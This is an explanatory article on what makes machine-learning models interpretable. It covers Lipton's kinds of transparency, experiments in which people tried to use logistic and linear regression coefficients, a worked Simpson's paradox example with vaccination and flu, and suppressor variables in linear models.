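# What it means for a machine-learning model to be interpretable

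## What a black box is and what transparency could mean

In everyday usage, a machine-learning model is interpretable if a person can understand and articulate the relation between its inputs and its output. This definition follows the wording of *Model Interpretability*, an entry in the online glossary of Statistics.com. People call a model a black box when nobody can articulate that relation. Logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating probabilities, is the usual example of an interpretable model. For a black box, the usual example is a neural network, especially the convolutional type common in image recognition.

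*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a report from the PHG Foundation, a British health-policy think tank, gives a definition of a black box that covers two cases. The observer may not know the model's inner workings, or may know them and still be unable to interpret them. A formula that a company keeps secret is an example of the first case, while neural networks usually fall under the second. As Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), developers typically have access to every number inside their network, yet they are often the first to ask for an explanation of it.

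### From features to a probability

Supervised learning produces both logistic regressions and image-classifying networks. A developer collects examples with their right answers, such as CT scans labelled by whether they show a tumour. A training algorithm then searches for a function that turns each input into something close to its answer. The resulting function, which is fixed once training stops, is the model. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, also call Newton's laws a model in this sense, and in their view these laws differ from a machine-learning model only in size. A model's individual inputs, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel, are its features.

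Logistic regression has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1x1 + ... + bnxn)))

Here p is the probability of some event, x1 to xn are the features, and b1 to bn are the coefficients, one weight per feature. The constant b0 sets the starting level. Training chooses the b's. The model multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds everything up, and the rest of the formula squeezes the sum, which could be any number, into the range between 0 and 1. The same equation rearranged is

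log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + ... + bnxn

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. On this scale the model is a sum, so one more unit of x1 adds b1, whatever the values of the other features.

An invented model for diabetes has b0 = −2, a coefficient of 0.1 for each point of body mass index above 25, and one of −0.2 for each weekly hour of exercise. A person with an index of 35 who exercises two hours a week has log-odds of −2 + 1 − 0.4 = −1.4, which is a probability of about 20 percent. A third hour of exercise would lower the log-odds by 0.2 for anybody, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. This person would drop from 20 percent to about 17, while someone at 50 percent would drop to 45. The effect of exercise is therefore easy to state, but the simple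 statement is about log-odds, a scale in which few people think.

A neural network also multiplies inputs by learned weights and adds up the products, but it does this many times. Its units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, are arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it, and the result becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer gives the prediction. A deep network is one with many layers.

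Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the grades of Portuguese school students to show how a model's parameters can lose their individual meaning. An imaginary researcher, Laura, first predicts the mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, from the grade in Portuguese alone. Her linear model predicts 10.46 for a student with an average Portuguese grade and adds 0.77 for each point above that average, so both numbers can be interpreted directly. Laura then fits a three-layer network to all the features in the data set. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, though the comparison is not quite fair because the network also had more features to work with. However, no single weight in the network can be interpreted in the same way. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect,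 depending on everything else in the network.

### Three kinds of transparency, and explanation after the fact

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept declaring their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished several meanings of the word. The main distinction is between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can learn from a model after training. Lipton then divided transparency by what a person is supposed to understand: the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that produced it.

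A model is simulatable, or transparent as a whole, if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. For the invented diabetes model, a person could do this with a pocket calculator. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thinks that the limits of human cognition keep the vagueness within a few orders of magnitude, and a model with a million coefficients is too large by any interpretation. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, are harder to classify. A tree may have a huge number of branches, but each prediction follows only a short path through them, so a person could simulate any one prediction without understanding the whole model.

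A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has its own meaning. For instance, a node in a decision tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model can be decomposable even if it is much too large to simulate. Because the inputs must also have meaning, a short formula is not decomposable if its features are anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton also warns against taking the meaning of coefficients at face value, since the coefficient for flu vaccination, for example, can change sign depending on which other features are included.

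Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge on a unique solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. When Lipton wrote, deep learning's optimisation methods worked, but nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. The name is a little unfortunate, because a trained model is an algorithm too, and someone could understand the training perfectly without understanding the model it produced. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), counts at least two algorithms in any machine-learning system, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns, and notes that Lipton's term covers only the first.

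A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's behaviour after training, without changing the model. For example, software might support a verdict of "malignant" by showing the doctor earlier tumours that the network represents in a similar way. Such an explanation need not describe the model's calculation. Lipton remarks that humans are interpretable only in this sense. People give reasons for their decisions, but for all anyone knows, the process that produces the reasons is separate from the one that produced the decision. Post-hoc explanation appeals to developers because they can keep the most accurate model and explain it later. But an explanation designed to satisfy its audience may sound plausible even when it is false.

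### Interpretable to whom

None of these definitions specifies who the person is. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms "to a human", and they expect needs to vary with the human and the task. A doctor at the bedside has little time to take in an explanation, while a scientist with a large biological data set may have days. An applicant rejected by a bank wants the reason for that one decision, and someone checking the bank for bias wants the general pattern of its decisions. Expertise matters too. A specialist may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are unnecessary where mistakes have minor consequences or where long use has already earned trust,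 and their examples include the automatic sorting of mail by postal code.

Zednik treats opacity the same way, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time. In Zednik's example of a bank's system for rating loan risk, the engineer who maintains the system needs to know about its internal variables, while the teller who types in the application needs to know what goes into each field and which output to pass on. A full list of the network's weights would help the engineer somewhat but would not help the teller.

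Interpretability is not a matter of taste, even though people differ in which aspects of a model they care about. Beisbart and Räz (2022) argue in *Philosophy of science at sea* that whether someone has properly dealt with a given aspect is a matter of fact. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest testing this by giving people an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output, or asking what would have to change for the output to be different.

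Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, base a definition on much the same idea. A function is interpretable for a user if the user, given the same input translated into familiar terms, always arrives at the same result as the function. If the two agree on only some inputs, the function is partly interpretable, so interpretability comes in degrees. Checking every input is infeasible for all but tiny models, since even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30. The field has not adopted this definition or any other, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still lists the formal conditions for calling a model interpretable as an open question.

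### Three questions under one word

The term "interpretable" is difficult partly because it covers three questions: what the function does, how it computes it, and why the world shows the pattern that the function has picked up. In an example from the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an image classifier is trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The function labels anything orange "basketball", and it computes that label by arithmetic on pixel values. Inspecting the weights can't show why orange went with basketballs, because the reason lies in how the pictures were collected, in this case without other orange objects such as pumpkins.

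The everyday definition is about what the function does, while Lipton's simulatability and decomposability are mostly about how it does it. In a small logistic regression, one formula shows both, which is largely why such models seem so open. With a neural network, an engineer can have the complete calculation and still be unable to summarise what it does, while an outsider who tests enough inputs can learn a good deal about what the network does without seeing a single weight.

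People often mistake an explanation of a model's prediction for evidence about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular post-hoc tools that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. About 42.5 percent of the papers treated the results as evidence about the real outcome, although the tools describe only the model's prediction of it. One study they cite took SHAP values to show what makes hotel guests satisfied. To see how wrong such interpretations can be, Wang and colleagues ran the tools on simulated data, where they knew the true relationships. The explanations often looked right on average but could be badly wrong in individual data sets, even when the model predicted accurately. Correlation between features was the main cause of these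 errors.

Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for the structure of a model and "explainability" for its connection to what scientists already know about the subject. Newton's law of gravity, they note, is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or is 1.0 in the same units, but only the version with the measured value describes the planets. Not everyone uses the words this way, and Beisbart and Räz see no good reason to separate them, but the distinction doesn't depend on the terms.

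### The common claim and Lipton's denial

Most people assume that logistic regression is transparent and neural networks are not. According to the Statistics.com entry, the coefficients in linear and logistic regression show the relationships directly, while neural nets need additional procedures to yield some understanding. Lipton had already challenged this view in 2015 in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, published on KDnuggets. At the time, a Google search for "neural network black box" returned 2,410,000 results. "Logistic regression black box" returned 600,000, and most of those pages mentioned logistic regression only as the interpretable alternative. Businesses act on this belief too. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has named interpretability as a reason for training its credit models with logistic regression.

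Lipton denies that linear models, among which he includes logistic regression, are strictly more interpretable than deep networks. He concedes that they have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, but not always in the other two kinds of transparency. A linear model with very many features loses simulatability, and one with heavily engineered features loses decomposability, whereas networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs whose meaning is plain. He even gives networks the advantage for some sorts of post-hoc explanation, because they learn representations rich enough to visualise or put into words. He insists that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first say in which sense.

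## Experiments in which people were shown a model's coefficients

A logistic regression with two features, like the invented diabetes model, is simulatable in Lipton's sense and about as readable as a model can be. Researchers often assume that such a model is also easy to understand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, counts linear models as transparent because a weight's "magnitude and sign directly indicate contribution". Several research groups have tested this assumption by showing people a small model and how it works, then asking them to use it.

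### The same coefficient for Alice and Bob

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) starts with an imaginary logistic regression that estimates the risk of a bad outcome, such as a loan default. Anyone with a risk of 0.5 or more counts as high-risk. Alice's risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25. Both want to know what would happen if a certain feature went up by one unit and everything else stayed the same, and both learn that the feature's coefficient is 1.61, roughly the natural logarithm of 5.

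The coefficient is in log-odds, so Alice has to convert it to find the change in her risk. Adding ln 5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 5. Her present odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.111, and five times that is 0.556. To get a probability, she divides the odds by one plus the odds: 0.556 / 1.556 = 0.357. Her risk would rise by 0.257, and she would still be low-risk. Bob's odds are 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.333. Five times that is 1.667, and 1.667 / 2.667 = 0.625. His risk would rise by 0.375, and he would become high-risk.

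The same calculation for a few other starting points shows how uneven the effect is:

| Starting risk | Odds | Odds after one more unit | New risk | Rise in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| 0.10 (Alice) | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.357 | 0.257 |
| 0.25 (Bob) | 0.333 | 1.667 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 45 | 0.978 | 0.078 |

Everyone in the table moves by the same 1.61 in log-odds. Alice goes from −2.20 to −0.59 and Bob from −1.10 to 0.51. Log-odds can take any value, but probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so equal steps in log-odds become smaller and smaller steps in probability towards either end. A small step d in log-odds changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)d. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.09 when p is 0.1 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. This approximation is inaccurate for a step as large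 as 1.61, but the pattern is the same.

As with the diabetes model, the change in risk depends on the starting risk, which depends on all the other features. "Five times the odds" is easy to misread as "five times the risk". The two are nearly the same at a starting risk of 0.01, but multiplying Alice's risk by five gives 0.50 instead of the correct 0.357, and multiplying Bob's gives 1.25, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

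### A straight-line version of the model

To find out how much trouble the log-odds cause, Dervovic and colleagues needed a similar model without them. They kept the weighted sum of a trained logistic regression and replaced the S-shaped curve that turns the sum into a probability with three straight pieces: a flat one at 0, a sloping one in the middle and a flat one at 1. They call the result a linearised additive model. For a logistic regression it has the form

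p = 1/2 + (b0 + b1x1 + ... + bnxn) / 5.2

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The number 5.2 (more exactly 5.199) is the width of the sloping piece, and they prove that, of all curves made of three straight pieces, this one has the smallest squared error against the S-curve. Nobody has to retrain anything. One divides the old coefficients by 5.2, and the new ones are in units of probability.

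Alice and Bob's coefficient becomes 1.61 / 5.2 = 0.31, which adds 0.31 to each person's risk. Dervovic and colleagues put Alice at 0.41 and Bob at 0.56, so Alice is still low-risk and Bob is still high-risk. The straight-line model would start them at slightly different risks from the ones Dervovic and colleagues used, about 0.08 and 0.29, and end at 0.39 and 0.60, but the classifications would be the same.

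The approximation makes a model's predictions worse, but only slightly on average. Dervovic and colleagues compared original and linearised models on public data about consumer credit and company bankruptcies. They measured how well each model ranked risky cases above safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The typical loss was 0.000 for plain logistic regression and 0.003 for two more elaborate additive models. They also measured calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. For example, if a well-calibrated model gives a group of people a 20 percent risk of default, about 20 percent of them should default. The average calibration error grew by about 0.005, and the error in the worst group of cases grew by about 0.03. For plain logistic regression, neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero.

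The averages do not show the loss of detail at the extremes, where any risk below about 7 percent becomes 0 and any above about 93 percent becomes 1. On data from Lending Club, an American loan company, the linearised versions of the elaborate models gave about 80 percent of cases a risk of exactly 0 or 1. Dervovic and colleagues accept that their method is unsuitable where the difference between, say, 97 and 99.99 percent matters.

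### Thirty-six practitioners

Dervovic and colleagues then sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their employer, JPMorgan. Forty-six responded. The analysis covers the 36 who successfully completed the training examples and answered more than 35 percent of the test scenarios.

Each of the six test scenarios showed two models side by side, both with two features and a constant. Model B was a logistic regression and Model A was its linearised version, but the questionnaire did not name either type. Respondents saw the coefficients, one set of inputs and the resulting outputs. They then saw a change to one input and had to predict, for each model, whether the output would go up or down (the direction task) and by how much (the magnitude task). The options for the magnitude task were around 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and "I don't know".

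This was hard because the same rise in an input could raise Model B's output by different amounts, depending on where the output started. Model B had a constant of −0.113 and coefficients of 0.301 and 0.614. In two of the questions, its first input rose by 3.455, which raised the log-odds by 3.455 × 0.301 = 1.04. When the output started at 0.088, this raised the probability by about 0.13, so the right answer was "around 0.10". When it started at 0.686, the probability rose by about 0.17, so the right answer was "around 0.20". For Model A, whose coefficient was 0.058, one multiplication gives 0.20 in both scenarios.

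On the direction task, respondents did only slightly better with the linearised model. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 3 to 16 percentage points. A small gap is to be expected, because the sign of the coefficient determines the direction in both models, and many respondents worked this out from the training examples. The gap was larger on the magnitude task, with an interval of 23 to 50 points. Most answers were right with the linearised model. With the logistic regression, the most common answer was "I don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few were right.

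The respondents hardly noticed the difference. When asked which model was easier to reason about, most chose neither, thirteen chose the linearised model and one chose the logistic regression. Many read the linearised coefficients correctly without being confident that they had, so Dervovic and colleagues suggest that anyone who supplies explanations should also give people a way to check their understanding.

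The sample was small and came from a single firm, whose researchers had invented the linearised model. The instructions advised respondents to let intuition guide their answers, although calculators were allowed. Nobody told them that Model B was a logistic regression, so they didn't have its formula unless they guessed it. Dervovic and colleagues conclude that skilled people can't reliably reproduce what a small logistic regression does. The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a respondent with the formula and a calculator could have answered every question. The study is better evidence that people with modelling experience can't tell the size of an effect just by looking at a logistic coefficient.

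### Following the calculation on a worksheet

Five years earlier, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, ran a test in which people did get the formula. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education. Each person worked through a logistic regression, a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, and a tiny neural network, using worksheets that broke each model down into simple steps. For the logistic regression, people filled in the result of each listed multiplication, worked out the total, and pasted a formula into a search engine. A result above 0.5 meant "yes". The features had letters for names and the data were artificial, so knowledge of the subject could not help.

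After each calculation, the participants saw a slightly changed input and had to give the new answer without a fresh worksheet, though their earlier figures were still on the screen. Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time. They analysed data from the 930 people who said they had tried properly and who passed a simple addition check.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
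|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Slack and colleagues read these results as support for the usual view that trees and logistic regressions are more interpretable than neural networks. The results for both tasks together do follow that order, and people did no better than chance with the network on the changed input. But 64 percent is an unimpressive score for a model with at most five features and written instructions, since guessing would get 50. If everyone who failed to do the calculation guessed instead, only about 27 percent did it correctly. On the original input, moreover, the difference between the logistic regression and the network was not statistically significant. People just took longer with the network, in some cases more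 than half an hour.

The test was also easier than the one at JPMorgan in that a yes-or-no answer depends only on whether the weighted sum is positive. People did not need to understand log-odds, and a small slip in the arithmetic would often not have changed their answer. Many people evidently still had trouble with a procedure that is simulatable by any definition. Slack and colleagues suspect that some of them never understood the task.

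### Pricing apartments with the formula in view

In a linear regression, log-odds play no part. The model predicts an amount, and a coefficient of 1,000 for each square foot means $1,000 for each square foot, whatever the other features are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used such a model in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, whom they recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of this formula:

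price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the formula gives $1,015,000. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly divided into five groups of about 250. Two groups had the two-feature model, and two had an eight-feature model that also used features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each pair, one group saw the coefficients and the other saw only the input features and the predicted price. The fifth group had no model. All groups saw all eight facts about every apartment. The researchers based the larger model on the smaller one and picked apartments for which the two agreed after rounding, so nearly every prediction shown was the same for both models. Any difference in behaviour between the groups with a model must therefore come from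 how the model was presented.

After ten practice apartments, the participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The first ten of the twelve were ordinary, but the last two were unusual in having more bathrooms than bedrooms.

People who could see two coefficients were clearly the best at guessing the model's prediction, as the researchers had expected. People who could see eight were the worst. The researchers had not planned that second comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result. This is awkward for the idea of simulatability, because a patient person can still work out a sum of eight products and a constant on paper, and Lipton would allow a simulatable model to be much larger. For people doing a short online job, the useful limit was apparently between two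 and eight features.

Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, people's estimates were as far from the model's predictions with the clear two-feature model as with the eight-feature black box. People with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions. In the first experiment, those with the clear two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear in the second.

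### Overlooking a third bathroom

The researchers included the two unusual apartments to test whether people would notice a large mistake. They made up the last one, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000 for it, of which $700,000 is for the second and third bathrooms. Nobody knows what such an apartment would sell for, but people without a model put its price much lower on average, and a sensible buyer would be unlikely to pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

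People who could see the $350,000 per bathroom corrected the model's price less than people with a black box did, although seeing that figure might be expected to make the problem easier to spot. There was no clear difference of this kind for the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000 when it had sold for $649,000, and people without any model came closer to the true price than people who had one.

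Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere in the United States. The results were much the same. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who didn't.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before hearing of any model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The experiment measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction, as a fraction of the distance between that prediction and the person's first estimate. Again, it made no significant difference whether people had the clear two-feature model or the eight-feature black box. But this time, visible coefficients did not make people any worse at correcting the unusual prices.

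The researchers thought of two possible reasons. One was that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the apartment, which they would have examined properly if they had priced it first. The other was anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still in view. Those who knew the formula had guessed accurately, so the number in front of them was very high. Those with a black box had guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

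The fourth experiment, with 800 people, had no guessing step, so participants had no earlier guess to anchor on. People who saw the coefficients still corrected the model less, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a message in red pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among these people, the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. This fits the idea that people had overlooked the extra bathrooms, although the experiment did not measure attention directly.

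Distraction may not be the whole explanation. In a pilot for the third experiment, people with the clear two-feature model made first estimates close to the model's prediction before they had seen it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the formula from earlier apartments and were using it themselves. If so, they had partly lost the independent judgement they could have used to catch the mistake.

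The experiments are limited as evidence about model coefficients in general. They involved one kind of model, one neighbourhood and laypeople, who received a flat payment of between $1.00 and $2.50 however well they did. Estate agents, or people spending their own money, might have looked more carefully. The two-feature model may also have seemed too crude to follow, since participants could see six more facts about each apartment. Still, participants did not follow the clear model more closely in any of the three experiments that tested this, and the weaker correction for the three-bathroom apartment appeared in three out of four.

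### Curves in place of coefficients

More recent studies have mostly used additive models, in which each feature has its own curve instead of a single coefficient. A reader looks up each feature's contribution on a graph, and the model still adds the contributions together. The contribution of temperature, for example, can rise up to a point and then fall.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. All of them knew that an available model was wrong by 80 bicycles on average. About half also saw its curves for temperature, time of day and four other features. Some participants then had to decide once whether to rely on the model for all 20 of their predictions. Seeing the curves made them only slightly more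 willing to do so, and the difference was not statistically significant. People were significantly more willing to use the model if they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, which confirmed an earlier finding by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues.

This result agrees with the apartment experiments, even though the task was different and participants were paid for accuracy. But it concerns people's willingness to use a model, not whether they understood the curves.

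*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes a small test of understanding, again with bicycle rentals. Features can interact. Eight in the morning is busy on working days and quiet on days off, so a single curve for the hour would be wrong for both. One type of model handles this with a main curve plus heatmaps, coloured grids that show the joint effect of two features. The paper proposes a model with separate curves instead, one for working days and one for days off. At 8 a.m. the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction and the other subtracts 122.

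Twenty-five people, from novices to experts in machine learning, used both kinds of display to answer questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They got 54 percent right with the curves and 34 percent with the heatmaps. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert, the figures were 65.4 and 30.8 percent, so expertise did not help with the heatmaps, although such displays are standard in the field. The sample was small, and the researchers did not balance the order in which people saw the two displays, so practice may account for part of the gap. But both models count as interpretable by design, and even with the curves the group got barely more than half of the answers right.

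### Checking a formula and living with it

Simulatability is useful to a reader who has the formula, enough time and a reason to look. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. If the model is a small logistic regression, the lawyer can recalculate the score, catch an error in it, and work out how changing one of the inputs would have affected it. Log-odds are awkward to work with, but Alice's calculation takes only four lines.

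Judging by these experiments, people who are only shown a model's coefficients can usually tell whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. In a logistic regression they are likely to misjudge by how much, and with any readable model they may trust a prediction they would have questioned if they had looked at the case first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's internals until users ask to see them.

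They do not recommend giving up on transparent models, and their own work shows one use for them. They looked at the model's coefficients to invent apartments that it would misprice. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they realised that adding bathrooms and changing nothing else would make the price absurd. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Participants in the clear conditions had the same coefficient on their screens, but they were pricing apartments, while the researchers were looking for a way to make the model fail.

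## Flu and vaccination: a coefficient depends on which inputs were chosen

A reader who converts log-odds correctly knows how a logistic regression's output responds to each feature, but may still draw the wrong conclusion about the world. In the flu example from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the coefficient for vaccination can change sign when the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The paper gives no numbers for this example, but a small invented data set can reproduce the effect.

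### One data set, two coefficients

Suppose a health service has records of 1,895 people for one winter. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | People | Flu cases | Odds of flu | Risk of flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, vaccinated | 700 | 100 | 100 / 600 = 0.167 | 14.3% |
| Old, unvaccinated | 200 | 50 | 50 / 150 = 0.333 | 25.0% |
| Young, vaccinated | 195 | 5 | 5 / 190 = 0.0263 | 2.6% |
| Young, unvaccinated | 800 | 40 | 40 / 760 = 0.0526 | 5.0% |

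An analyst first fits a logistic regression with vaccination as the only feature, coded 1 for vaccinated people and 0 for everyone else. Because the model leaves out age, only the totals matter. Of the 895 vaccinated people, 105 caught flu, so their odds are 105 / 790 = 0.1329. Of the 1,000 unvaccinated people, 90 caught flu, so their odds are 90 / 910 = 0.0989. With a single yes-or-no feature, the best-fitting model reproduces both odds exactly, and the coefficient is the logarithm of their ratio, ln(0.1329 / 0.0989) = ln(1.344) = +0.30. Because the coefficient is positive, vaccination appears to raise the risk of flu.

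The analyst then adds age, coded 1 for old and 0 for young. Among old people, the odds ratio between vaccinated and unvaccinated is 0.167 / 0.333 = 0.5. Among young people it is 0.0263 / 0.0526, which is also 0.5. The new coefficient for vaccination is therefore ln(0.5) = −0.69. Being old multiplies the odds by 6.33, which gives age a coefficient of 1.85, and the constant is ln(0.0526) = −2.94:

log-odds of flu = −2.94 − 0.69 × vaccinated + 1.85 × old

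For an old vaccinated person the sum is −1.78, which gives a probability of about 14 percent, as in the table. Vaccination now appears to halve the odds.

The sign changes because 78 percent of the vaccinated people are old, compared with 20 percent of the unvaccinated, and old people catch flu much more often. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Neither model contains an error. An insurer that knows only who was vaccinated should expect more flu among the vaccinated (11.7 percent) than among the unvaccinated (9.0 percent). Someone deciding whether to get vaccinated needs the coefficient from the model that includes age, and also has to assume that vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age are otherwise alike. If people with weak immune systems are more likely to get vaccinated, −0.69 understates the protection. Adding immune deficiency to the model would then change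 the coefficient again, and we can't tell from the data when the list of features is complete.

Leaving a feature out of a logistic regression can change another feature's coefficient even if the two features are unrelated. In the example of Alice and Bob, the coefficient of 1.61 multiplies the odds by five. Suppose that half of a population starts with a risk of 0.10 and half with 0.50, and that a coin toss decides who gets the extra unit. The extra unit raises the risk to 0.357 in the first half and to 0.833 in the second. A model without the feature that separates the two halves can only fit the average risks, which are 0.30 without the extra unit and 0.595 with it. The ratio of those odds is 3.43, so the coefficient is 1.23 instead of 1.61. Because the coin toss rules out any hidden difference between people who get the extra unit and people who don't, the change comes entirely from the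 S-shaped curve.

### Sugar intake and blood glucose

Adding features does not always bring a coefficient closer to the effect people care about. In his earlier KDnuggets article, Lipton imagines a logistic regression that predicts diabetes. One might expect sugar intake to have a positive coefficient, but if the model also includes blood glucose, a much better predictor, training shifts the weight to that feature. The coefficient for sugar intake may then end up near zero, or even negative if the model has many correlated features.

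This would not show that sugar is harmless. A coefficient describes what happens when one feature changes and the others stay the same. If eating sugar promotes diabetes by raising blood glucose, then holding blood glucose constant removes the effect. Age had to go into the flu model because it influences both vaccination and illness, whereas blood glucose hides the effect of sugar because it is a step between sugar and the disease. In a table of data, both appear as columns that correlate with the others, so the analyst needs outside knowledge to tell them apart.

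Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of explanation methods, that coefficients do not adequately measure each feature's contribution when features are correlated. One remedy they describe is commonality analysis, which divides the variation a model explains into parts unique to single features and parts shared by several. For the diabetes model, it could show that most of the predictive information in sugar intake is also in blood glucose. That is more informative than a coefficient of zero, but it does not show which of the two causes the other.

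### A coefficient for pure noise

A feature can also get a large coefficient when it has no relation to the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart, then often assume that the sensors with large weights lie over the brain regions involved.

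In their simplest example, one sensor picks up the brain signal s together with a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance:

x1 = s + d  
x2 = d

The best model is x1 − x2, which recovers s exactly. If the first sensor reads 7 and the second reads 5, the signal is 2. The weights, 1 and −1, are equally large, although the second sensor contains no information about the mental state. It is like weighing a clothed person and subtracting the weight of the clothes, which the calculation needs even though it contains no information about the person's body. Statisticians call a feature such as x2 a suppressor variable.

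In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the useless sensor, x2, gets twice the weight of the useful one, x1. The average reading of x1 is 1.5 in one mental state and −1.5 in the other, while the average of x2 is zero in both. The correlation with the mental state is 0.83 for x1 and 0.04 for x2. But the noise in the two sensors is negatively correlated, so when noise pushes x1 up, x2 tends to go down. Adding twice x2 to x1 therefore cancels much of the noise, reducing its variance from 1.02 to 0.42, and leaves the difference between the averages at 3. The combination x1 + 2x2 has a correlation of 0.92 with the mental state, the best that any model can achieve here. Haufe and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, a relative of logistic regression, but with enough data from this set-up a logistic regression would give the same two-to-one ratio. They warn that a surgeon who relied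 on such weights could cut into the wrong part of the brain.

They also offer a correction for linear models, which replaces each feature's weight with its covariance with the model's output. In the simplest example the output is s. The disturbance d is unrelated to s, so x2 has zero covariance with the output, while x1 has positive covariance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms for a similar two-feature problem that this correction gives the suppressor no importance. Permutation importance, a popular method that shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become, does give the suppressor some importance. Shuffling the heartbeat readings would ruin the predictions, so the score correctly reflects the model's reliance on them, but it doesn't show that they are connected with the outcome.

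The same mistake can lead to bad advice. An explanation may list inputs to change to get a different prediction, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that these may include a suppressor. Changing the suppressor would alter the model's output but not the real outcome.

### How an algorithm chooses between similar features

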